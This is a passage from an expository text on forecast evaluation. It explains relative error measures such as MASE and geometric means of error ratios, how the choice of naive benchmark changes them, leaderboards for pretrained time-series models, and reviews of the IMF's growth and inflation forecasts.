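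The choice also affects which forecasts look good, because the mean minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error. Prestwich and colleagues simulated demand for a spare part that customers want in only one period out of five, usually one unit at a time. The median demand is then zero, but a warehouse that always forecast zero would never stock the part. The zero forecast had an MAE of 0.20, against 0.32 for Croston's method, a standard technique for such data. Croston's method had the lower mean squared error, 0.16 against 0.20. With Croston's method as the benchmark, the zero forecast therefore has a relative MAE of 0.63 and a relative RMSE of 1.11.

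A model's developer can exploit this deliberately or benefit from it by accident. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) criticises papers that compare methods by MAE when only the proposed method was trained to minimise absolute error and all its competitors were trained to minimise squared error. The new method then has an advantage unrelated to its design. Reporting both relative MAE and relative RMSE would often expose the problem.

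Some analysts ignore the size of the errors and count how often the forecaster was closer than the benchmark. The model in the example has a "percent better" score of 25 per cent, because it was closer in three years out of twelve (it tied in six). Prestwich and colleagues object that such counts treat one large error as less serious than two tiny ones.

### When the benchmark's error is close to zero

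Suppose growth in year 2 of the example had been 3.01 per cent instead of 2. The benchmark, which predicted 3, would have missed by 0.01 instead of 1, and the model, which predicted 4, would have missed by 0.99 instead of 2. The relative RMSE would improve from 0.84 to 0.81, and the relative MAE would barely change. But the ratio of the model's absolute error to the benchmark's for that year would be 99, which would raise the MRAE from 1.13 to 9.2 and the GMRAE from 1.02 to 1.41. Among the averages of ratios, only the MdRAE would stay the same.

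If growth had been exactly 3 per cent, the ratio for the year would be infinite, and if both forecasts had been exactly right, it would be 0/0. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler point out that relative errors have an undefined mean and an infinite variance. Collecting more data therefore doesn't stabilise the MRAE, because another near-zero denominator eventually occurs.

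Exact zeros are common in real data. Hyndman and Koehler used three ordinary series to show this: monthly returns on Disney shares, monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, and one series from the M3 competition, a large forecasting contest. The M3 series has equal consecutive observations, so the no-change forecast is sometimes perfect and any ratio to its error is undefined. For spare parts, where one month without sales often follows another, the no-change forecast is perfect much of the time. Some analysts trim the extreme ratios, but the result then depends on where they trim.

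The geometric mean can also fail in the other direction. A single perfect forecast by the model gives a ratio of 0, which makes the product, and therefore the GMRAE, 0 however bad the other forecasts were.

Ratios of averages are much safer, because the denominator is zero only if the benchmark is perfect in every period. When a central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged for a year, for example, the no-change forecast has an RMSE of zero, and a forecaster who was off by a hundredth of a point has an infinite relative RMSE.

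### MASE

Hyndman and Koehler proposed to take the denominator from the training data instead. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecaster's MAE by the average error that a no-change forecast made, one step ahead, over the training period:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+n} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} |y_i - y_{i-1}|}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training observations and $n$ the number of forecasts. For seasonal data, the denominator usually compares each value with the one from the same season a year earlier. The denominator is zero only if the training series never changes (or, in the seasonal version, repeats itself exactly), and it can be computed even when there is only one forecast to score. Of the measures Hyndman and Koehler tried, MASE was the only one they could compute for all three of their series. A squared version, RMSSE,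 uses root mean squares.

At longer horizons, a MASE of one doesn't separate forecasts that are better than naive from those that are worse, because the denominator contains only one-step errors. People often read it that way, and the same reading was wrong for the MdRAEs in the Indian inflation paper. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the no-change forecast's average error twelve steps ahead is √12, or about 3.5, times its one-step error. So the best possible forecast has a MASE of about 3.5, and a forecast with a MASE of 2 at that horizon would have easily beaten the naive forecast. In their analysis of the M3 data, Hyndman and Koehler correctly explained a value of 2 as errors about twice as large as the naive method's one-step errors in the training data.

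The threshold can be wrong even one step ahead if the series becomes more volatile. In the twelve-year example, a forecast that growth will stay the same as last year misses by 3.1 points on average from year 2 onwards. If growth had typically changed by 2 points a year before then, this naive forecast would have a MASE of about 1.5.

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compares 24 methods with a seasonal naive forecast for predicting monthly spending by 1,887 customers of a marketplace for field technicians, up to six months ahead. The seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 1.235. Twelve methods scored below one, and another eleven scored between one and 1.235. One of those eleven was AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, which scored 1.035. It beat the naive forecast, although a MASE above one is usually taken to mean the opposite.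 Islam and Mohammed themselves describe a score below one as beating the reference, but the threshold in their results is 1.235.

Good models can also have large values. *EIDOS* (2026), a paper on a pretrained forecasting model, reports results for five strong models on five-minute readings from computer servers. Their MASEs were 1.6 to 1.8 at the short horizon, 4.4 to 4.6 at the medium horizon, and 3.3 to 3.5 at the long horizon. Nobody can tell from these figures alone whether any of the models beat a naive forecast.

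Dividing the forecast's MASE by the naive forecast's MASE on the same test data fixes this. On a single series, the training-data scale cancels and the result is the relative MAE.

Prestwich and colleagues also mention the objection that two series with identical forecasts and outcomes can have different MASEs because their histories differ. This is partly the purpose of scaling, since an error of 2 is more serious in a series that rarely moves. But it also makes the MASE depend on how much history the analyst includes. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark described below, takes the scale from a fixed training split, whereas *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) takes it from all the history up to each forecast. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) warn in *fev-bench* that updates to pandas, a widely used data library, can change the seasonal period that a program infers from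 the dates, and therefore the MASE.

### Averaging over many series

Comparisons of forecasting methods usually cover hundreds or thousands of series. The errors differ in units and size from one series to another, so the analyst computes a ratio for each series and then averages the ratios. The arithmetic mean is a poor choice for this average.

Suppose forecaster B's error is twice forecaster A's on one series and half of A's on another. With A as the benchmark, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, so B seems 25 per cent worse. With B as the benchmark, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so A seems 25 per cent worse. The ranking depends on which forecaster is in the denominator. If a third forecaster is the benchmark, the ranking can depend on that choice too, because the mean ratio will be lower for whichever of A and B has errors more like the benchmark's.

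The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, whichever forecaster is the benchmark. In general, for $N$ series with errors $E_i$ for the forecaster and $E^*_i$ for the benchmark,

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E_i}{E^*_i}\right)^{1/N} = \frac{\left(\prod E_i\right)^{1/N}}{\left(\prod E^*_i\right)^{1/N}}$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every forecaster, so changing the benchmark multiplies all the scores by the same number and can't change their order, though it can move a score from one side of 1 to the other. Philip Fleming and John Wallace made this argument in 1986 about tests of computer speed, and forecasting researchers now cite them for it.

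Andrey Davydenko and Robert Fildes brought the idea to forecasting in 2013, in a study of how experts adjust sales forecasts. They proposed the average relative MAE, a geometric mean of each series' relative MAE $r_i$, with weights equal to the number of forecasts $n_i$ for that series:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right)$$

They also criticised the usual practice of averaging MASEs across series. Each MASE is already a ratio to a naive error, so the average is an arithmetic mean of ratios and is biased in favour of the benchmark, as in the example of A and B.

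However, a nearly perfect forecast on one series can dominate a geometric mean. Suppose that a forecaster's error is 5 per cent larger than the benchmark's on 99 series and a thousandth of the benchmark's on one, perhaps because that series follows an exact formula that the forecaster's program recognises. The geometric mean of the 100 ratios is 0.98, which is below one even though the forecaster was worse on 99 of the series. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 for this reason. With that limit, the score in this example is 1.002, which is only just above one, and the choice of 0.01 is a convention. The median ratio, 1.05, would describe this forecaster better than either mean.

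The analyst also has to decide what counts as one series. Islam and Mohammed studied a marketplace that has been forecasting revenue with last year's figure for the same month, adjusted for recent momentum. This rule ranked 2nd of 19 methods on the marketplace's total revenue, where no method was significantly better, but 23rd of 25 on individual customers, where 19 methods were significantly better. The two comparisons used different numbers of methods and dates, but when both used the same 19 methods and the same dates, the rule still ranked 2nd on the total and 17th on customers.

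This is because customers' ups and downs cancel out in the total, which moves by about 7 per cent of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32 per cent for the median customer. Almost any method can forecast such a smooth total. Weighting customers by size only moved the rule from 23rd to 20th, so the equal weight that a per-customer average gives small customers explains little of the result. Based on this test, a company that plans its overall budget could reasonably choose a different method from one that plans visits to each customer.

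### Benchmarks for general-purpose forecasting models

Error ratios have become the main way to compare time-series foundation models, a new kind of forecasting model. Developers pretrain these models on a large collection of series and then apply them, without further training, to series they have never seen. The evidence for them is mostly their scores on a few public benchmarks. ("Benchmark" here means a collection of test tasks, not a naive forecast.) The three largest general benchmarks all compare models against the seasonal naive forecast.

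Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built the oldest of them, *GIFT-Eval*, from 97 tasks across 23 datasets in areas such as energy, sales and health care. They divided each model's errors, measured as percentage errors for point forecasts, by those of the seasonal naive forecast, and also reported its average rank across the tasks. The leaderboard has since moved to MASE, and *$t_0$* (2026), a report on a new pretrained model, describes the current method. For each task, the evaluators divide the model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same test data, then take the geometric mean over the 97 tasks. A score of 1 therefore means "as good as the naive forecast", unlike a raw MASE of 1. They score probability forecasts in the same way, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to whole distributions.

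Shchur and colleagues built fev-bench from 100 tasks, 46 of which include additional information such as prices or promotions. Their skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the ratios, with the limits mentioned above. It isn't comparable to a skill score based on the MSE, because it uses absolute or quantile errors rather than squared errors. Quantile errors score a forecast's estimated range of outcomes. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest benchmark, TIME, with 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, to reduce the risk that models had already seen the answers in training. It keeps GIFT-Eval's scoring.

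| Benchmark | Tasks | Summary score | Best pretrained model in *$t_0$* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | geometric mean of ratios; average rank | 0.667 (MASE), 0.456 (CRPS) |
| fev-bench | 100 | skill score; win rate | 48.7% (quantile error) |
| TIME | 98 | geometric mean of ratios | 0.640 (MASE), 0.536 (CRPS) |

TimesFM-3.0 is the best model in all three rows. Its errors are about a third smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's for point forecasts and roughly half the size for probability forecasts. Part of the larger improvement on probability forecasts probably reflects the naive forecast's crude uncertainty estimates.

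The win rate in fev-bench is the share of comparisons, over all tasks and other models, in which a model has the smaller error. It can disagree with the skill score, which measures a model's average gain over the naive forecast. In the original results, a combination of statistical methods had a higher win rate than CatBoost, a method based on decision trees (45.5 against 34.4 per cent), but a lower skill score (20.7 against 23.0 per cent). The statistical methods crashed or ran out of time on four tasks, and Shchur and colleagues gave them the naive forecast's score on those tasks.

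The choice between absolute and squared errors matters less here than in the twelve-year example because these scores average over many cases. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) ranked models by both relative RMSE and MASE, and the two rankings had an agreement score of 0.87 to 0.91 in each group of tests, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Shchur and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much of the gap between two models is luck in the choice of tasks. They draw 100 tasks with replacement from the original 100, recompute the comparison between the two models, and do this 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results is the confidence interval. Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of the other models at the time, but the intervals for the next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, overlapped so much that either could have been second.

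Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, argue that forecasting leaderboards are less precise than they look. Many tasks reuse the same data at different horizons, so GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks amount to only 28 independent datasets by their count. The smallest difference that so few datasets could reliably detect was 6.8 places in the average rank, while the typical gap between neighbours in the top ten was 0.91 places. Detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets. They found the same pattern on fev-bench and TIME, where none of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten was statistically distinguishable. BOOM, which has 2,554 series of monitoring data from computer systems, was the only leaderboard where models in the top ten could be distinguished, and only five of the nine pairs remained distinguishable when they grouped related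 series together.

They also found a practical reason to prefer geometric means of ratios to average ranks. A model's average rank depends on which other models are in the table, so a new entry can change the order of two old ones. Across four leaderboards, 43 pairs of models in the top ten swapped places after an update in which neither had changed. On GIFT-Eval, three submissions from unrelated organisations in one week reversed the order of three existing entries. New entries can't reorder old ones when models are ranked by a geometric mean of ratios to a fixed naive forecast.

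But the ratios depend on how the evaluator runs the model. Sikder and Pillutla ran four open models on 70 of the GIFT-Eval tasks, first with the documented amount of history and then with only the last 512 observations. The shorter history raised the errors of two models by 15 per cent, more than the 12 per cent spanned by the leaderboard's top ten. None of the leaderboards records how much history a model received.

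Qiao and colleagues warn that pretrained models often forecast a nearly flat line for series with large swings, and that this line can still earn a competitive score because it avoids large errors. In one of their plots, TimesFM-2.5 has a MASE of 0.66 on a series with sharp spikes, even though its forecast misses the spikes.

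## How the choice of naive forecast changes the ratio

The leaderboards for pretrained models all divide by the same seasonal naive forecast, so their scores are comparable. Most evaluators choose their own denominator, and a different choice can change the ratio more than a better forecast would. In the twelve-year example, the model had a relative RMSE of 0.84 against a constant forecast of 3 per cent growth. The ratio would have been 0.51 against a forecast that each year's growth would equal the previous year's.

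### One model against four benchmarks

This comparison covers years 2 to 12 because a forecast that uses last year's growth needs a previous year. Over these eleven years, the squared errors add up to 31 for the model, 44 for the constant forecast and 118 for last year's growth. The table also includes a forecast of zero growth and one halfway between 3 per cent and last year's growth.

| Benchmark | Sum of squared errors | Benchmark's RMSE | Model's relative RMSE |
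|---|---|---|---|
| Zero growth | 167 | 3.90 | 0.43 |
| Last year's growth | 118 | 3.28 | 0.51 |
| Halfway | 70 | 2.52 | 0.67 |
| Constant 3 per cent | 44 | 2.00 | 0.84 |

The model's own RMSE is 1.68 points in every row. Last year's growth is a poor forecast in this economy because good and bad years usually alternate. Growth was 8 per cent in year 8, so the rule predicts 8 per cent for year 9, but actual growth was 2 per cent. That error contributes 36 to the rule's sum of squared errors of 118.

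A constant forecast of 3 has a relative RMSE of 0.61 against last year's growth. The model has a relative RMSE of 0.84 against the constant forecast, so its relative RMSE against last year's growth is 0.84 × 0.61 = 0.51. A developer could correctly say that the model cuts the RMSE by 49 per cent, but the constant forecast cuts it by 39 per cent.

### Forecasting the level of a growing series

The effect is larger when the forecast is for the level of a series that grows, such as output, and the benchmark is no change. Suppose the logarithm of output is a random walk with a drift of $\mu$ a year and shocks with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A constant-growth forecast by someone who knows $\mu$ misses only the shocks, while the no-change forecast also misses the trend, which amounts to $h\mu$ after $h$ years:

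$$\text{MSE}_{\text{no change}} = h\sigma^2 + h^2\mu^2 \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{constant growth}} = h\sigma^2$$

Dividing the second by the first and taking the square root gives the relative RMSE of the constant-growth forecaster against no change:

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{constant growth}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{no change}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + h\mu^2/\sigma^2}}$$

With average growth of 2 per cent and shocks of 2 per cent, the RMSE five years ahead is about 4.5 per cent for a constant-growth forecast and 11 per cent for a no-change forecast, a ratio of 0.41. The constant-growth forecast achieves this ratio, which would be impressive for a forecaster, using only the economy's average growth rate.

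| Horizon | $\mu$ = 2%, $\sigma$ = 2% | $\mu$ = 2%, $\sigma$ = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 2 years | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 5 years | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 10 years | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The ratio falls as the horizon lengthens, because the trend adds to the no-change forecast's MSE in proportion to $h^2$, while the shocks add only in proportion to $h$. A forecaster with no skill can therefore report a better ratio by forecasting further ahead. The ratio is also lower for a stable economy than for a volatile one, although average growth is the same in both columns.

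The formula gives 0.48 for the twelve-year example, where growth averaged 3.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. This is close to the constant forecast's U2 of 0.50 in the section on Theil's coefficients. The American forecasters whom Zarnowitz compared with a no-change forecast of GNP had the same advantage, because GNP usually rose. Anyone who knew that could have achieved part of their improvement over the no-change forecast.

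### When a drift term weakens the benchmark

A forecaster who doesn't know the average change has to estimate it, and the estimate is never exact. With $T$ past changes, the estimated drift has a variance of $\sigma^2/T$. The forecast adds the drift $h$ times, so it also multiplies the error in the drift by $h$:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{estimated drift}} = h\sigma^2 + \frac{h^2\sigma^2}{T} = h\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{h}{T}\right)$$

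For a growing economy this matters little. With twenty years of data, the five-year ratio in the table rises from 0.41 to 0.46. But if the series has no trend, the estimated drift is pure noise, and a benchmark that includes it is worse than no change. A forecast of no change then has a relative RMSE of $1/\sqrt{1 + h/T}$ against the benchmark. For an exchange rate forecast twelve months ahead, with the drift estimated from five years of monthly data, this is 0.91, so a forecast of no change appears to cut the RMSE by 9 per cent.

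The MSE is lower with an estimated drift than without one if $|\mu|$ is greater than $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, that is, if the true average change is larger than the standard error of its estimate. For the daily dollar–euro rate in the first section, the average change was smaller than its standard error, so there is little reason to put a drift in the benchmark. But if a country's output grows in most years, leaving out the drift makes the benchmark much too easy to beat.

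### Average growth or last growth

When the forecast is for a growth rate, the usual choice is between the past average and the latest value. Suppose growth has a variance of $s^2$ around a stable average, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between growth rates $h$ periods apart. The average misses by the usual variation in growth. The latest value adds the variation at the starting date, minus whatever the two dates have in common:

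$$\text{MSE}_{\text{average}} = s^2 \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{last growth}} = 2s^2(1-\rho)$$

The latest value is a stronger benchmark than the average only if $\rho$ is above one half. When growth rates are uncorrelated, the average has a relative RMSE of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, against last period's growth. In the twelve-year example the correlation from one year to the next is about −0.4, so the constant forecast did even better.

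The choice of naive forecast makes some recent results hard to interpret. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) forecasts GDP growth with machine-learning models, and every model beats a random walk at every horizon, with relative RMSEs between 0.64 and 0.77. If the random walk repeats the latest growth rate, as it usually does in such work, and quarterly growth is close to uncorrelated, then a forecast of average growth would also have a relative RMSE of about 0.71. The models may have learned something beyond the average, but these ratios are not evidence that they did.

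The same models' results for inflation vary oddly with the forecast horizon. One of them, a regression that drops weak predictors, has a relative RMSE of 0.75 one quarter ahead, 0.64 at two quarters, 0.96 at four, 0.67 at six and 0.86 at eight. Seasonality is one possible explanation. If prices rise faster in some quarters than others, the latest value is a decent forecast for the same quarter next year but a bad one for two quarters ahead, in the opposite season. The gains at two and six quarters would then come partly from a benchmark that ignores the seasons, and using the latest value from the same quarter of the year would have been fairer.

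The ratio also depends on how an agency measures growth. Growth over the same quarter a year earlier is the sum of four quarterly growth rates, and this quarter's figure shares three of the four with last quarter's. Even if the quarterly rates are independent, successive figures have a correlation of 0.75. The average then has a relative RMSE of 1.41 against the latest value when forecasting one quarter ahead. So for the same economy, the latest value can be a weak benchmark for quarter-on-quarter growth and a strong one for growth over a year. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which estimates Singapore's GDP growth before the official figures come out, uses the latest growth rate as its naive forecast and acknowledges that its strength depends on the series. It also argues that beating a forecast that uses only the last data point makes an improvement more credible, but this is true only if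 the last data point is hard to beat.

A country's growth over one decade is a weak guide to its growth over the next. Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, regressed countries' average growth in income per head over ten years on their growth over the previous ten, using data on 142 countries for 1950–2010. The coefficient was between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the method. In their main regression, next-decade growth is 1.26 per cent plus 0.31 times past growth, so a country that grew by 6 per cent a year over the past decade would be expected to grow by 3.1 per cent a year over the next. The range they give around this figure, 2.7 to 3.5 per cent, can only describe the average of many such countries. Past growth explains just 11 per cent of the variation, so any one country could easily be far outside that range.

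With a correlation of 0.31, a forecast that every country will grow at the average rate has a relative RMSE of 0.85 against a forecast that each country's growth will continue at its past rate. The regression, which gives past growth the best weight, has a relative RMSE of about 0.95 against the average forecast, so using past growth reduces the RMSE by only about 5 per cent.

### The IMF's growth forecasts against the average

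The most thorough test of official forecasts against average growth covers those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its *World Economic Outlook*, published each April and October, forecasts growth for almost all of the IMF's 190 member countries, for the current year and each of the next five. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines the forecasts for 2004–17 country by country. It uses the statistical tests from *An Analysis of the Forecasting Performance of the World Economic Outlook* (Timmermann, 2018), which covers 1990–2016 and also reports results for the world and for groups of countries.

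Both papers call their measure Theil's U, but it is the MSE ratio against a running average of past growth:

$$U_h = \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_{t|t-h})^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y}_{t|t-h})^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{t|t-h}$ is the IMF's forecast for year $t$, made $h$ years earlier, and $\bar{y}_{t|t-h}$ is the average of growth up to year $t-h$ (or up to the previous year, for current-year forecasts), so the benchmark never uses growth rates from after the forecast date. By this formula, $U$ is the share of the variation in growth that the forecasts failed to predict, although both papers describe it as the share that they predicted. The researchers measured actual growth by the figure that the IMF reported in the autumn of the following year.

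The results for the world and three of the groups are below. The forecasts for two to five years ahead are the autumn ones.

| Forecast | World | Advanced economies | Fuel exporters | Commonwealth of Independent States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year, autumn | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Current year, spring | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Next year, autumn | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Next year, spring | 1.27 | 1.08 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
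| Two years ahead | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Three years ahead | 1.37 | 1.23 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Four years ahead | 1.44 | 1.27 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Five years ahead | 1.41 | 1.19 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The current-year forecasts of world growth are far more accurate than the past average, because forecasters have already seen data for part of the year. The autumn forecast for next year is slightly more accurate than the average, with a relative RMSE of 0.93. The relative RMSE is 1.13 for the spring forecast for next year and about 1.18 at longer horizons. Beyond about a year, therefore, assuming that world growth would equal its past average would have produced smaller errors.

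The spring forecast for next year was worse than the average in ten of Timmermann's thirteen groups. The worst ratio, 2.39, is for countries with IMF lending programmes. Timmermann nevertheless concludes that both current-year and next-year forecasts are notably more accurate than the naive benchmark. That conclusion fits the autumn forecasts much better than the spring ones.

Even the gain in the autumn forecasts for next year came from one part of the sample. Timmermann kept a yearly running total of the average's squared error minus the IMF's. For the world, the IMF was behind in most of the early years, its whole lead came from 2003 to 2009, and the two were about equal after 2010. For the advanced economies, the IMF trailed until 2008 and was then far more accurate in 2009.

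Much of the loss at long horizons comes from optimism. The five-year forecasts of world growth were too high by 0.96 points on average and had an RMSE of 1.61 points, so the bias accounts for about 36 per cent of the MSE. Without it, the MSE ratio would have been about 0.9 instead of 1.41. Nobody could have known the exact bias in advance, but earlier reviews had found that the IMF tended to predict too much growth. The average does not have this bias, so it is hard for an optimistic forecaster to beat.

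Celasun and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual countries. Three-quarters of countries had ratios below about 0.6 for the spring forecast of the current year and below about 0.4 for the autumn one. For the spring forecast of the next year, about a quarter had ratios above 1, and the median advanced economy was at 1. At three to five years, the average was more accurate than the IMF in close to half of countries. These results leave out 2009 and years with major natural disasters or cross-border wars, because such events are essentially unpredictable. Leaving out 2009 removes the largest errors of both the IMF and the average, but also the year in which the IMF's next-year forecasts for advanced economies gained the most.

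### Good ratios from bad benchmarks

Celasun and colleagues found that fuel exporters had some of the largest errors but also some of the lowest, and therefore best, ratios. The median fuel exporter's RMSE was around 3.7 points at three to five years, about twice the figure for advanced economies. Celasun and colleagues conclude that the forecasts for these countries are more accurate than one would expect given how volatile their growth is.

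Another possible reason is that the benchmark was very bad for some groups. The clearest case is the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The five-year forecasts for this group had the largest RMSE in Timmermann's results, 4.40 points, and the smallest ratio, 0.15. Together these imply that the benchmark average had an RMSE of about 11 points ($4.40/\sqrt{0.15}$), compared with 1.4 points for the world by the same calculation.

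A sensible naive forecast of annual growth should not miss by 11 points. The probable cause is the collapse of output in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up. The running average was then based mostly on years when output fell steeply, so for a long time it predicted further falls. To beat it, the IMF's forecasters only had to expect the collapse to end. Several former Soviet republics are also fuel exporters, so the collapse may partly explain the good ratio for fuel exporters too. A benchmark that used only growth since 1995, or growth in other countries, would have been harder to beat.

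The countries with IMF programmes had an RMSE of 2.02 points for the spring forecast for next year, below the fuel exporters' 2.76, but their MSE ratio of 2.39 was about three times the fuel exporters' ratio. The IMF's forecasts for these countries were about 1.7 points too high on average. The IMF assumes in these forecasts that the country will meet the programme's targets, which many countries don't, while the average of past growth requires no such assumption.

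### A different benchmark for inflation

For inflation, Timmermann switched the naive forecast to a random walk because annual inflation is more persistent than annual growth. The IMF's forecasts of world inflation had MSE ratios of about 0.70 for next year, falling to between 0.59 and 0.37 at two to five years. For growth, the ratio was about 1.4 at the same horizons.

These figures have different denominators, so they don't establish that the IMF is much better at forecasting inflation than growth. At five years, the random walk forecast is the inflation rate five years before the target year. If inflation rates that far apart are uncorrelated, then by the formula above a simple average would have an MSE ratio of 0.5 against this benchmark. Most of the IMF's apparent gain could therefore have come from predicting something close to average inflation. Timmermann's reason for the switch is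 sound at short horizons, where inflation is persistent, but weaker at five years. Also reporting the ratio against the average would have shown whether the IMF did better than that.

In the emerging and low-income groups, the IMF was less accurate than even the random walk at two years and beyond. (These results exclude inflation rates above 25 per cent, which would otherwise dominate the MSEs.)

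### The same IMF forecasts with five naive methods

An earlier review reached a more favourable conclusion about long horizons. de Resende (2014), in *An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth*, written for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, compared forecasts three, four and five years ahead with several mechanical methods, using data for 1990–2012. The IMF's RMSE was lower than that of every one of them. For the five-year spring forecasts the ratios were:

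| Naive method | IMF's relative RMSE |
|---|---|
| Linear trend | 0.84 |
| Random walk | 0.86 |
| Average of the last five years | 0.74 |
| Smoothed trend, stiff | 0.72 |
| Smoothed trend, flexible | 0.67 |

The smoothed trends come from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a flexible line through past output. Economists at the IMF often use it, but it was the weakest benchmark in the table. The IMF appears to have reduced the error by a third in the last row, but only by a sixth in the first. Some of the table's other entries look unreliable. For the five-year autumn forecasts, the ratio against the random walk is 0.29 or 0.85, depending on whether the actual growth figure comes from one year after the event or two. Such a small change in the data should not have such a large effect, so the 0.29 is probably an error or the result of an extreme observation.

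The five methods don't include the long-run average, which was hard to beat in the later reviews. That explains part of the difference in conclusions, but probably not all of it. The IMF's RMSE in this comparison was about 5 percentage points, far more than the roughly 2 points Celasun and colleagues found for a typical country. Volatile countries must therefore have had a large influence on it, and the IMF has done best relative to naive forecasts in those countries. Averaging over countries first, as the third section discussed for other data, would probably have given less favourable ratios.

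### One growth rate for every country

Hellwig (2018), in *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts*, chose an even simpler benchmark. In a given year, Hellwig's "Null model" uses the unweighted average of all countries' growth since 1970 as its forecast for every country at every horizon.

The IMF's spring forecasts were substantially more accurate than this constant in the short run, but their lead shrank at longer horizons. At five years the constant had a slightly lower MSE, though the difference could be due to chance. The IMF did better in advanced economies, but even there its lead was no longer statistically significant at five years.

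A global average can compete with forecasts by economists who know each country partly because drift estimates are imprecise. If a country's growth varies by 4 points from year to year, its ten-year average will typically be about 1.3 points ($4/\sqrt{10}$) away from its true long-run rate. The global average is then a better guide, unless countries' true rates typically differ from it by more than 1.3 points. The low persistence that Ho and Mauro found suggests that lasting differences are often modest.

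Hellwig's own explanation is overfitting. Forecasters see a few decades of data for a complicated economy and give too much weight to details that happened to matter in those decades, so their forecasts vary too much. To measure this, Hellwig regressed actual growth on the forecasts, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did. For five-year forecasts of low-income countries, the slope was only slightly above one half, so the forecasts would have been more accurate if the IMF had moved them almost halfway towards the average. In advanced economies, annual growth forecasts showed no systematic sign of overfitting. The IMF's forecasts also depended on the previous year's growth much more than actual growth did, especially at long horizons, which is another sign of overfitting.

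Hellwig improved on the constant by using a regression on a few variables, such as past growth and income per head, with a penalty that shrinks their influence. The regression was more accurate than the IMF's forecasts at all but the shortest horizons, and significantly more accurate at five years, mainly because of low-income countries.

Hellwig raises one objection to all such comparisons. The IMF tells its economists to predict the most likely outcome, not the average one. Celasun and colleagues point out that growth in most countries is skewed, because occasional wars and crises lower it much more than any boom raises it. The most likely growth rate is then higher than the average, so a forecaster who predicts it correctly will seem too optimistic and have a higher MSE than necessary, which gives the benchmark of average growth an advantage. This could explain some of the optimism, but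 not why forecasts differ too much between countries.

### Forecasts that assume growth will last

Ho and Mauro used their regression as a benchmark for much longer forecasts. When the IMF and the World Bank assess whether a low-income country can repay its debts, they project its growth for up to 20 years. Ho and Mauro compared 308 such projections for 70 countries with what the regression would have predicted. The projections were too optimistic both for fast-growing countries, which were expected to keep growing quickly, and for slow-growing countries, which were expected to recover more than past experience would justify. The gap was larger at longer horizons. Over 20 years, projecting growth half a point too high each year matters a great deal. In one of their illustrations, a debt that should have stayed at 50 per cent of GDP ended up above 90 per cent.

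Most of those years had not yet happened, so Ho and Mauro could not score the projections against outcomes. The "optimism" they report is the difference between the projections and a benchmark, and the finding is only as convincing as that benchmark. They defend the benchmark by showing that forecasts from such regressions had a much smaller bias than the IMF's past forecasts. Because the regression ignores everything particular to a country, they suggest using it to alert forecasters to systematic errors rather than to replace the economists.

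Dividing the errors of such forecasts by those of a "same growth as the last decade" rule would probably have given a ratio below one, because that rule exaggerates persistence even more than the economists do. The ratio would have been higher if the benchmark had been the average or the regression.

Sholomytskyi (2026), in *Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts*, studied the IMF's projections for 29 economies over 1999–2023 and again found them optimistic about growth. Countries also grew and slowed down together less in the projections than in the actual data, and this gap did not narrow over the period. Sholomytskyi suggests that economic models that include such links between countries could serve as a baseline check on the IMF's medium-term forecasts. Such a model would be a more demanding benchmark than an average, but building it would involve many more choices.

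### Reporting several benchmarks

Because the ratio depends so much on the denominator, there is a good case for reporting ratios against more than one benchmark. A ratio against zero growth is relevant to someone who would otherwise plan for no growth, while a ratio against average growth shows whether the forecaster can tell a good year from an ordinary one. The benchmark can also be another forecaster. In Timmermann's results for current-year and next-year growth, the median country's ratio of the IMF's RMSE to that of Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys private forecasters, was between 0.95 and 1.00. This suggests that the IMF is about as good as its competitors. But the private forecasters also predicted too much growth for next year, and the ratio does not reveal a mistake that both forecasters make.

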